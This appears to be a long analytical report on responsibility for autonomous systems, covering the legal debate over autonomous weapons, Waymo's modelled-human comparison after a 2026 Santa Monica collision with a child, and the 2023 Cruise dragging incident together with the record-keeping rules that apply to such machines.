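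The ship's crew could have checked too. If the survey drone flew at 30 metres a second, it needed 200 seconds to cover six kilometres, long enough for a lookout to raise binoculars or an officer to make a radio call. A missile flying ten times as fast would have left 20 seconds. Fast missiles are a good reason to have an automatic mode, but not a reason for the designers to let the system fire just as quickly at a slow drone.

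Pacholska also proposes changing the law for weapons that could rewrite their own rules of operation beyond limits set in advance. No such weapons existed when she wrote. At present, a state is responsible for such a weapon through the commander who wrongly chose to use it. That seems unfair to the commander if the weapon had passed its legal review and was used in conditions like those of its tests, but malfunctioned. She would treat the weapon as an agent of the state, much like a state organ such as the army, so that its conduct counted as the state's own. The weapon would not become a legal person or bear any blame.

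This would settle who is responsible for the weapon, but a court would still have to decide whether the weapon's conduct was wrongful. If a reasonable mistake excuses a soldier, the court would need an equivalent for a machine that has no beliefs. It could consider whether a competent crew with the same sensor data would have fired, or whether the weapon's error rate stayed within the limits its reviewers had approved, though the two tests could lead to opposite rulings on the same shot.

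### Heller and Bo on human and machine error

Comparing a weapon with a competent crew depends on how well real crews perform. Heller argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that critics compare the weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly. He cites a 1993 study in which naval officers trained in air defence judged incoming aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. The officers neglected base rates and the reliability of their sources, and they gave more weight to evidence that supported their conclusions. Experienced officers did almost no better than trainees. If the ship's system had referred the drone to the bridge, the crew might still have shot it down.

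Many critics want "meaningful human control", meaning that a person can follow an attack and stop it. Heller thinks this is too much to expect of people in battle. Operators tend to trust a reliable machine too much, or to distrust it after a warning, and do badly when they have to switch suddenly from idle monitoring to an urgent decision. He prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, when they have more time to think and are less afraid, people choose a lawful target or class of targets and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers could.

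Heller also answers the objection that nobody could be punished for an autonomous weapon's unforeseeable errors. He accepts this, but points out that the same is true of soldiers' honest mistakes. A soldier who mistakes an ambulance for a tank lacks the intention that a war crime requires, even if he was grossly careless. The lack of punishment therefore counts against autonomous weapons only if they would make such errors more often than people do.

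Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody can cleanly compare humans with autonomous weapons, because armed forces mostly combine people and machines. People label the training data and write the target profiles, and the software then shapes what other people see and approve. She cites a report in +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people as targets. One of the report's sources said staff spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. An error in such a system is attributable to the people and the software together. Bo adds that militaries have no published error rates for human targeting, and that a machine's test results may not hold in the next war.

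This weakens Heller's narrower point about criminal law less than it weakens his prediction that machines will come to obey the law of war better than people. Still, a navy could replay the same recorded tracks to crews alone, to the system alone and to crews using the system, and count the wrongful shots and missed attacks in each case. The exercise would not reproduce real fear or a real enemy's tricks, but it would be better evidence than a general belief in human judgement or machine accuracy.

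The two agree about much of the present law on criminal responsibility. Bo accepts that the gap exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She expects prosecutors to look less for people who meant to kill civilians and more for people who failed to supervise a system or knowingly ran a risk. Criminal responsibility would then depend heavily on what the system's developers and users could foresee.

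She also fears that courts will blame whoever was nearest. In some aviation accidents, investigators kept focusing on the pilot even as control shifted to automation. The nearest person on the warship would be an officer who had no time to intervene. One of Heller's examples suggests a fairer approach. An officer activates a weapon without knowing that it confuses police uniforms with military ones, but its programmer knows. Heller thinks the programmer could be convicted even though the officer could not. Investigators of the drone incident should likewise find out who knew that the system gave small civilian craft high scores.

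### The launch or the engagement

Certification places the main judgement before the launch, when people decide to use the weapon. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the law of war does not allow judgement to end there. An attacker has to verify the target, and he reads this duty as applying to the particular person or object attacked. At six in the morning the captain could establish that the rival's attack drones were lawful targets, but he could not verify anything about a survey craft that might still have been on a trailer.

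The International Committee of the Red Cross suggests that operators must finish verifying targets before they activate an autonomous weapon. Sari thinks this is impossible when people choose only a category of target and leave the weapon to find its members. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally open to attack, and identifying the individual target. People can do some of this beforehand, but the last step has to wait until the weapon finds something. Judging whether an attack would do disproportionate harm to civilians also has to wait, since nobody can weigh that harm against the value of an unidentified target.

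This seems right, but a machine cannot owe a legal duty, so it is unclear who is at fault when the later part goes wrong. The most workable answer is probably that the people who plan the attack owe the whole duty, including the part they leave to the weapon. A record of the engagement is then evidence of whether they had good reason to rely on the weapon.

Looking only at a single engagement can also hide how foreseeable an error was. Suppose the ship's system wrongly fires on 1% of the harmless drones it meets, and these errors are independent.

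| Harmless drones met while the system is on | Expected wrongful shots | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% |

A captain who switches the system on for an hour in an empty sea can reasonably consider a mistake unlikely. One who leaves it on for a month off a busy coast should expect to destroy about two innocent craft, even though an error is no more likely in any one encounter. On Buchan's test, the month's first mistake was foreseeable, although nobody could have predicted which drone it would involve. If the system regularly misidentifies one model of survey craft, the errors are not independent, and the ship may shoot down several in a row.

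It makes more sense for courts to judge both the launch and the engagement than to judge either alone. They would review the launch to decide whether the expected errors were acceptable for that place and threat, and the engagement to find out whether something happened that the launch decision had not allowed for. If the drone was broadcasting an identification signal that the system should have read, for example, the likely explanation is a malfunction. Courts that reviewed only the engagement would miss the overall error rate, but if they reviewed only the launch, a state could approve a high error rate once and never have to explain an individual shot.

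The captain's responsibility also continues after six o'clock. If the third country had announced its fisheries survey by radio at eight, he could have taken the system out of automatic mode. Leaving it on would then have been a new decision, made with better information than he had at the launch. Without such a warning, the captain has a fair defence. The people who approved automatic mode for slow drones near a busy coast have a much weaker one, because they could have had the system alert the crew and wait.

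### US policy and the UN talks

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Sari cites in its January 2023 version, sets out American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from its operator. The definition includes weapons that a supervisor can override, so it would cover the ship's system even with an officer watching. The directive permits such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean approving every shot. The captain's decision at six might satisfy this requirement if he understood how the system would treat civilian drones.

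A group of government experts holds the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and booby-traps. The chair's draft of 5 June 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by its operator. The description excludes systems for which the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined "the specific target or group of targets". The draft is not binding, so states remain subject to the existing rules on the use of force and the conduct of war.

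The wording could matter a good deal if states adopt it. A draft from November 2024 said "identify and/or select", which could cover a weapon that performs only one of those functions without a human. The 2026 wording seems to require both. The exclusion might also be too wide. A navy that set its system to fire on hostile drones could claim it had already determined the "group of targets", although the system still had to work out which drones belonged to that group. Sari argues that neither identification nor selection is ever fully automatic, because people set the criteria, and that negotiators should focus on how operator and machine divide the work.

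The expert group agreed in its 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts even when they involve autonomous weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must obey the law of war. The warship's state therefore could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software, but it could still argue that an honest and reasonable mistake was not a wrongful act.

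## A Waymo car hits a child in Santa Monica: comparison with a modelled human driver

Several proposals would judge autonomous weapons by what a competent crew would have done with the same data, but no standard model of that crew exists. Road safety engineers have made more progress. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has spent years building mathematical models of an attentive driver. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the company cited such a model to argue that a human driver would have hit her harder.

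### The crash on 24th Street

Two federal agencies opened inquiries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates why accidents happen and recommends changes, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and can order recalls. The basic facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from a school security camera and from the car.

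At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January, the Waymo dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of an elementary school. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one on its far side, moved towards its front and crossed quickly through the gap between it and a Chevrolet Suburban SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

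That spot was in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, and the car had left an adjacent 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier. Police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened its inquiry, says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV. It also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The NTSB's later account, which describes a queue at a stop sign, is probably more reliable because it is based on the video. In either version, a careful driver had some warning that a child might appear.

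Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that its car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. That would have been much worse, since a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. But both impact speeds are Waymo's figures, and the NTSB has not published an impact speed.

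Neither agency appears to have reached a conclusion. The NTSB still marked its account as preliminary in September 2026.

### How the modelled driver works

Waymo did not name the model in its statement. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* links the phrase to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), which describes a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modelled driver is sober, awake and always watching the road ahead. Waymo concedes that a driver who is always this attentive "simply does not exist in the human population".

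The hardest part of such a model is the response time. Older guidance used fixed figures, such as those Marc Green proposed in 2000: about 0.7 seconds for an event the driver expects, 1.25 for an unexpected one and 1.5 for a surprise. Engström, Liu and colleagues object in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (2022) that response times depend heavily on the situation and that it is often unclear when to start timing. A car drifting slowly out of its lane, for example, gives no definite moment to start from, unlike a brake light coming on in a laboratory test.

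Their solution is to measure response time from when the driver has reason to be surprised. The driver begins with an expectation, for instance that the car ahead will keep moving, and then sees evidence against it. For each kind of conflict, people study recordings and mark when that evidence begins and when it is complete. A statistical model predicts the response time from the interval between the two marks. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the interval is short and the driver reacts quickly, while the driver reacts more slowly to a danger that develops gradually. Engström and colleagues fitted the model to real crashes and near misses from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded volunteers as they drove. Waymo has since used other recordings of ordinary driving to extend the model to more kinds of conflict.

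After the response time, the modelled driver brakes and may also swerve. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also took the strength of these manoeuvres from crashes and near misses. The braking reaches a maximum of 8.3 m/s² in just over a quarter of a second. They simulated straight-line braking and a swerve to each side, and excluded any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb.

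Scanlon and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing how the results would be used. Waymo put its own software in place of one of the drivers in a simulation. In 16 cases the software faced a sudden danger that someone else had created. It avoided 12 of those crashes, while the modelled human avoided 10. It reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the modelled human. The sample is small and comes from one city with speed limits of up to 45 mph, so it gives limited evidence about a child on a slow street.

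The peer reviewers examined the general method, not the calculation for Santa Monica. To produce the 14 mph figure, someone at Waymo presumably had to decide when the girl would have begun to surprise a driver. Wessling (2026), in *NHTSA to investigate Waymo after an AV hit a child*, noted that the figure was hard to verify because Waymo had not released video of the crash.

### A quarter of a second or five miles an hour

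A simple equation gives a rough idea of what Waymo's two speeds imply. If a car brakes at a constant rate a, its speed v after a distance d is given by v² = v₀² − 2ad, where v₀ is its speed before braking. As an illustration, take a to be 8 m/s², close to the maximum in Waymo's model. A car slowing from 17 mph (7.60 m/s) to 6 mph (2.68 m/s) then needs:

d = (7.60² − 2.68²) / (2 × 8) ≈ 3.2 m

Slowing only to 14 mph takes about 1.2 m, so the modelled human began to brake about 2 m later than the Waymo. At 17 mph, that is a delay of roughly a quarter of a second. If braking builds up gradually in both cases, as in Waymo's model, the braking distances rise to about 4.1 m for the Waymo and 2.1 m for the human, but the delay hardly changes.

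The 14 mph figure is sensitive to small differences in response time. In this illustration, a human who reacted a tenth of a second sooner than the model would have hit the girl at just under 12 mph, and one who reacted a tenth of a second later would have hit her at 16 mph. Real attentive drivers surely differ by at least that much, but Waymo's model uses a single estimate of response time for each situation.

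Approach speed matters as well. Suppose that the girl appears at the same distance and that the Waymo always starts braking 3.2 m from her. Suppose also that the human always starts a quarter of a second later than the Waymo. The impact speeds would be:

| Approach speed | Waymo | Modelled human |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, the limit where the crash happened | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph, the car's actual speed | 6 mph | 14 mph |
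| 15 mph, the limit about 40 feet earlier | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 2 mph |

The Waymo would have stopped in time from any speed up to about 16 mph. From 12 mph, it would have needed only about 1.8 m to stop. A human with slower reactions who approached at 12 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo did after approaching at 17 mph.

These figures are only an illustration and do not reconstruct the crash, because they treat the girl as a fixed obstacle. She was moving fast and had almost crossed the car's path, coming from its left before its right front corner hit her. If the car had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her even without stopping. A slower approach would therefore have given her more time to get clear, as well as shortening the car's stopping distance.

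Waymo's model cannot test this, because it assumes the human did everything the car did before the danger arose, including driving at the same speed. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish conflict avoidance, which includes obeying speed limits and allowing for blind spots, from collision avoidance, which is emergency braking or swerving, and they use the model to measure only collision avoidance. That is a reasonable way to isolate one skill, but it means the "fully attentive human" in Waymo's statement was also driving past the queue at 17 mph, only because the car was.

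A reader of the statement would probably imagine a driver who was attentive all the way down the street. Waymo's own 2022 article reports that the company's software prevented more than half of the avoidable fatal crashes through early caution, such as slowing to let another car turn, without any urgent manoeuvre.

### Appropriate caution near a school

NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians present. Under this question, the comparison begins with the drive along 24th Street rather than when the girl appeared. Similarly, the Supreme Court in Barnes v. Felix rejected judging an officer only by the moment of threat.

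The car may have been speeding in the 15 mph zone, but the distances don't establish that it was. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was, because it was doing 17 mph so soon after leaving the zone. But if the car left the zone at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph about 9 m later, just before it braked, it would have accelerated at about 0.7 m/s², which is gentle for a car that has recently turned out of a junction. The car's speed log would show how fast it was going inside the zone.

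Even if the car obeyed both limits, it may have been going too fast. California law forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the conditions, whatever the posted limit. The argument for slowing down is that the queue of tall vehicles hid the pavement, the school day was about to start, and the car had itself just made a drop-off outside the school. All of this information was available before the collision, so the argument doesn't rely on hindsight.

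Slowing down there would also have caused little delay. Covering 100 m at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about five and a half seconds longer. Over a thousand such trips, that adds up to about an hour and a half, which seems modest if it prevents even one serious injury to a child.

The best argument against slowing to 12 mph is that a hidden child could step out from almost any row of parked or queuing cars. If the software slowed to that speed beside all of them, city journeys would take much longer and impatient drivers behind might take risks to overtake. The case for 12 mph therefore depends on whether the software could identify places like this one, where children were much more likely than usual. A map of schools and the time of day would help it identify many of them. The case also depends on how often children run out at such places, which Waymo may be able to estimate from its own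 recordings.

An earlier starting point could also help Waymo. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, told KQED that Waymo cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed. The table supports his point about severity, since a car approaching at the legal limit of 25 mph would have hit the girl at about 19 mph even if it had reacted as the Waymo did. The Waymo may look good from either starting point when compared with a typical parent late for work, but only from the later one when compared with a cautious driving instructor.

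NHTSA has asked Waymo for information that would help answer its question, including video of the 30 seconds before contact, with the car's speed and planned path. It also asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its cars detect children and groups of children. The public copy of Waymo's reply contains the requests but not the answers.

By November 2025, officials in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 cases since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars illegally passed school buses. Riggs told KQED that some of these were more complicated than the reports suggested and that, because the company can patch the whole fleet, it "shouldn't repeat the same error twice". That depends on the patch working. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency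 uses such queries to check whether an earlier recall was adequate.

### The careful and competent driver

Some legislators have already chosen which human drivers to compare self-driving vehicles with. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles for these vehicles. The principles must aim to make them at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer overall than they would be without self-driving vehicles. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the system it creates depends on further regulations. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

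The phrase comes from the British offence of careless driving, which a person commits by driving below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Courts consider both what the driver could be expected to know and what the driver actually knew. The standard applies to the whole drive, including the approach to a collision. Under the Highway Code, which courts may consider, people should drive slowly near schools and be particularly aware of young pedestrians. A British court could therefore readily ask whether 17 mph was too fast on 24th Street.

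The standard is also higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. But it gives engineers no number to design for. Two sensible people could disagree about whether a careful driver would have passed that queue at 12 mph or 17, and a company needs an answer before it releases the software.

UN vehicle rules are more precise. Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, governs systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Its guidance includes a simple driver model for deciding which collisions a system should be able to avoid. When another vehicle cuts in, timing starts once that vehicle's centre has moved 37.5 cm from the middle of its lane. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking 0.6 seconds later.

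Scanlon and colleagues criticise fixed response times like this one because the same figures apply whether the danger is sudden or gradual. But an advantage over Waymo's approach is that two laboratories given the same cut-in should get the same answer, because no one has to decide when the driver would have become surprised.

The UN model was not designed for a child near a school. A car at 17 mph travels almost 9 m in 1.15 seconds, so a driver with the model's response times might well have hit the girl without braking at all. That comparison would make the Waymo look even better, although its conduct would be the same. The regulation separately requires a system to avoid hitting pedestrians who cross in front of the car, but only if nothing obstructs the view of them.

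### Who chooses the driver

The organisation that picks the reference human can influence the result a great deal:

| Reference human | Chosen by | What the comparison covers | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drivers in the same cities | Insurers' researchers | Crashes per mile | It includes all driving |
| NIEON | Waymo | One emergency response | When the danger arises, at the car's own speed |
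| Driver model in UN Regulation No. 157 | Governments | Motorway conflicts such as cut-ins | When the other vehicle leaves its normal path |
| Britain's careful and competent driver | Parliament, with details left to ministers | Driving in general | The law sets no fixed point |

Waymo developed the human model, ran it on its own crash and announced the result. It also uses the model as one of many methods for evaluating new software before release, according to Waymo (2022). The company had an obvious interest in the outcome, but it published the method more than three years before the crash, so it did not design a poor driver for this comparison. It also chose to model an unusually attentive driver. The larger problem is the choice of starting point, which the public statement did not explain.

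In June 2026 Waymo introduced a successor, ReD (Reference Driver), developed with Delft University of Technology (Waymo, 2026). The company describes it as a model of a "careful and competent" driver, which is almost the wording of the British Act. Waymo also says that ReD can represent a driver who anticipates trouble and avoids it, which would address NIEON's main weakness.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind the modelled driver. The simulated driver repeatedly predicts several ways another vehicle might move. It assumes at first that others will obey the rules of the road, and drops this assumption when one visibly breaks them. It makes a new plan when the accumulated evidence that its current plan is failing reaches a threshold. It chooses the plan that best satisfies a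 set of preferences, such as keeping to a desired speed, staying in lane, avoiding collisions and leaving a safety margin.

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three situations: a car ahead that brakes, an oncoming car that swerves across, and a car that fails to give way at a junction. They adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two, then used the same settings for the third, which is a fair test of whether it generalises. None of the three situations involves a pedestrian. As far as the published description shows, the human drivers were not selected as examples of good driving, so reproducing their behaviour does not establish what a careful person ought to do.

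Two settings would largely determine such a model's result for Santa Monica. One is the desired speed, because a simulated driver with a desired speed of 17 mph will pass a school at that speed unless something else in the model outweighs it. The other is the assumption that people follow the rules. Drivers need some such assumption to get anywhere, but most parents would say a careful driver doesn't make it about nine-year-olds at drop-off time. Both settings are judgements about acceptable risk, and it would be better for a regulator to make them in public than for a company to make them inside a model.

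Comparing a whole fleet with ordinary drivers avoids the problem of the starting point. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, compared crash records in four cities and found that Waymo cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, possibly because reportable crashes were defined inconsistently. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026), which reports these results, argues that ordinary drivers kill and injure so many people that being safer than them should not be enough.

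The crash rates are good evidence that replacing human drivers with Waymo cars makes these streets safer, and since they cover all driving, they reflect cautious approaches as well as quick braking. But they cannot show whether one car was driving too fast on one street. A fleet could be far safer than human drivers overall and still have a fault in how it handles schools, because school streets make up a small part of its mileage. Britain's two aims reflect this, since a company could make roads safer overall and still fall short of a careful driver in particular places.

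For a crash like this one, it would be fairer to run the model twice. The first run would start when the girl appeared and would measure the emergency response, as Waymo's did. The second would start at the left turn onto 24th Street and simulate a driver who chose the approach speed from what the car's sensors had recorded up to each moment. Researchers could base that choice on the speeds of driving instructors or other trained drivers passing schools at drop-off time. The results should include a range of response times instead of one. If the careful driver in the second run usually stopped in time, the car would have approached too fast, even if Waymo's claim about its braking were correct.

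## The Cruise collision of 2023 and the laws on what a machine must record

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing Fifth Street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled. The robotaxi hit her, stopped for an instant and then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

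Cruise (2024) released two long reports on its 2023 collision, while Waymo has published little of its data on the Santa Monica crash. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to examine what the car's software did. Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants, and that the public copy of its analysis is heavily redacted.

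### What the software inferred

Exponent went through the car's data frame by frame and timed each event from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman:

| Seconds | What happened | What the software inferred or did |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She stepped into the road against the signal | It was tracking her correctly as a pedestrian |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph | It predicted that neither she nor the Nissan would enter its lane |
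| −1.9 | The Nissan was carrying her on its bonnet and roof | By now it was identifying her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane | It had not yet begun to brake |
| −0.25 | The car was doing about 19 mph | It detected something in the way and began to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hit her | It classified the collision as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second | It began a manoeuvre to pull over |
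| 5.8 | The car was still dragging her | It detected a mismatch between the wheels and ordered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | The car stopped for good | |

The side-impact error caused the dragging. The software located a collision using the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. The lidars (laser sensors) that supplied this position detected only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but Cruise had programmed the car to respond to a side impact by moving to the outermost lane to get clear of traffic. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

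The software never recognized that a person was under the car, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The car stopped because her body held back one wheel and the software treated the difference in wheel speeds as a fault. Otherwise, it could have kept driving for up to 100 feet or a full block in search of a place to stop, according to an account of what Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, told colleagues the next day.

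The video alone would have shown that the car dragged her, but not why. The fault lay in where the software placed her and in its rule for side impacts. The logs ruled out a failure to recognise her as human as the cause, because Cruise's collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. Someone who had only the video might easily have guessed that this failure was to blame.

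The software had under two seconds between the car hitting her and moving off, but Cruise's engineers had written the rule it followed long before. They could have made the car stay still after hitting anything other than a vehicle until a person had looked at the pictures, which reached Cruise's remote staff within seconds. This would have blocked a lane for a few minutes. In November 2023 Cruise recalled its cars to install software that would have kept the car still in this situation.

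### Exponent's human driver

Exponent also considered whether a reasonable human driver would have hit her. Unlike Waymo, it used a range of response times from published research. Drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds to stop, but only 2.9 seconds passed between the two impacts. Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

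That calculation slightly underrates the human driver. The Cruise car covered the distance in 2.9 seconds while barely braking, and it would have taken longer if it had braked hard. Exponent calculated elsewhere that the car could have stopped in time by braking 0.78 seconds before its own impact. A driver who responded to the Nissan's impact in 2 seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before that point, just early enough if they braked as hard as the car could. A driver who took 2.2 seconds would have been too late. Exponent's conclusion therefore holds for most of its range of response times but not for the fastest.

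The 0.78-second figure also casts doubt on Exponent's finding, which favours the company, that the car might have hit her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That impact came more than two seconds before the last moment for braking, and the software should not have needed two seconds to respond. Unless the redacted pages describe a further delay, a car that braked promptly would have stopped well short of her. Instead, the car sped up slightly, from 17.6 to 19.1 mph. Exponent does count the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

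The comparison is much simpler for the dragging. Exponent says an alert driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

### What Cruise left out

At 3:45 the next morning Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues that the car had apparently moved with the woman beneath it. He inferred this from data at the company's remote-assistance centre. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, had been ready since 2:14, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it finished uploading the rest of the car's data at 6:28. More than 100 employees learned of the dragging before Cruise briefed officials that day.

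In meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. They planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. Wood's internet connection kept failing, and in the NHTSA meeting he paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. The city's police, fire and transport officials saw the whole video that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

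NHTSA also required a written account of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left this largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging, and neither the first report nor the ten-day update mentioned it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash but took ten days to give the DMV a copy. It also told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her, and kept saying so for hours after its leaders knew about the dragging.

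As Koopman (2024) observes, much of Quinn Emanuel's report is about who knew what and who said what to whom. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. It did not interview the regulators. It also found gaps in Cruise's records, and could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the DMV or which employees had opened the photographs from the scene. Cruise's records of what its staff did were much poorer than its records of the car's actions, which were timed to a hundredth of a second.

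The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise later agreed to three payments, all for what it had told officials rather than how its car drove. It offered the California Public Utilities Commission $75,000 and settled for $112,500 in 2024. That September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal that deferred prosecution. That admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more charitable conclusion.

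### What the law requires companies to record

Cruise's own logs were far more detailed than the law required. California law at the time required a driverless car to store its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the data had to be kept for three years. A company that stored only that much would have had nothing on the dragging, which came after the impact. Other laws on recording have similar gaps:

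| Rule | What it captures | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Events that help to identify risks and monitor the system | At least six months | The companies that supply and use the system, and authorities on request |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | When automated driving starts, ends, hands over or detects a collision | Until newer entries replace old ones | Whoever national law allows |
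| UN Regulation No. 160 | Speed, braking and similar data from about five seconds before a crash to a fraction of a second after | Until someone downloads it or a later crash overwrites it | In the EU, national authorities, for accident research |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | The company's own account of the crash | The company files within days and updates later | NHTSA, and the public except for confidential parts |

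The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 12, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mostly defines this duty by its purpose. It sets minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data all other systems must record. Their logs could probably comply without containing any confidence scores.

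The EU has postponed the duty from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the extra burden on companies to delays in technical standards and national oversight. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the new dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension. Systems on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. Critics quoted in Soares's *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (2026) warned that the exemption rewards companies for selling risky systems early.

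Even then, the Act will not directly cover a Patriot battery or a robotaxi, because it excludes military systems and leaves cars largely to vehicle law. The 2026 regulation treated machinery similarly, although *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

UN Regulation No. 157, the lane-keeping rule, requires a log that mainly shows whether the driver or the system was in control. Times in the log are recorded to the nearest second and may be off by one second either way. The Cruise car braked, hit the woman, stopped and moved off again within 2.1 seconds, so such a log could not show how long the software had for each step. It also would not show that the software had inferred a side impact.

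Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which resemble simple flight recorders. One normal trigger is a change in speed of more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. After hitting the woman, the Cruise car slowed at a peak rate of 1.17 times gravity. Even if it had held that rate for 150 milliseconds, its speed would have changed by only about 6 km/h. Unless something else, such as an airbag, had triggered the recorder, it would have stored nothing. If it had been triggered, the record would have ended before the car moved off again.

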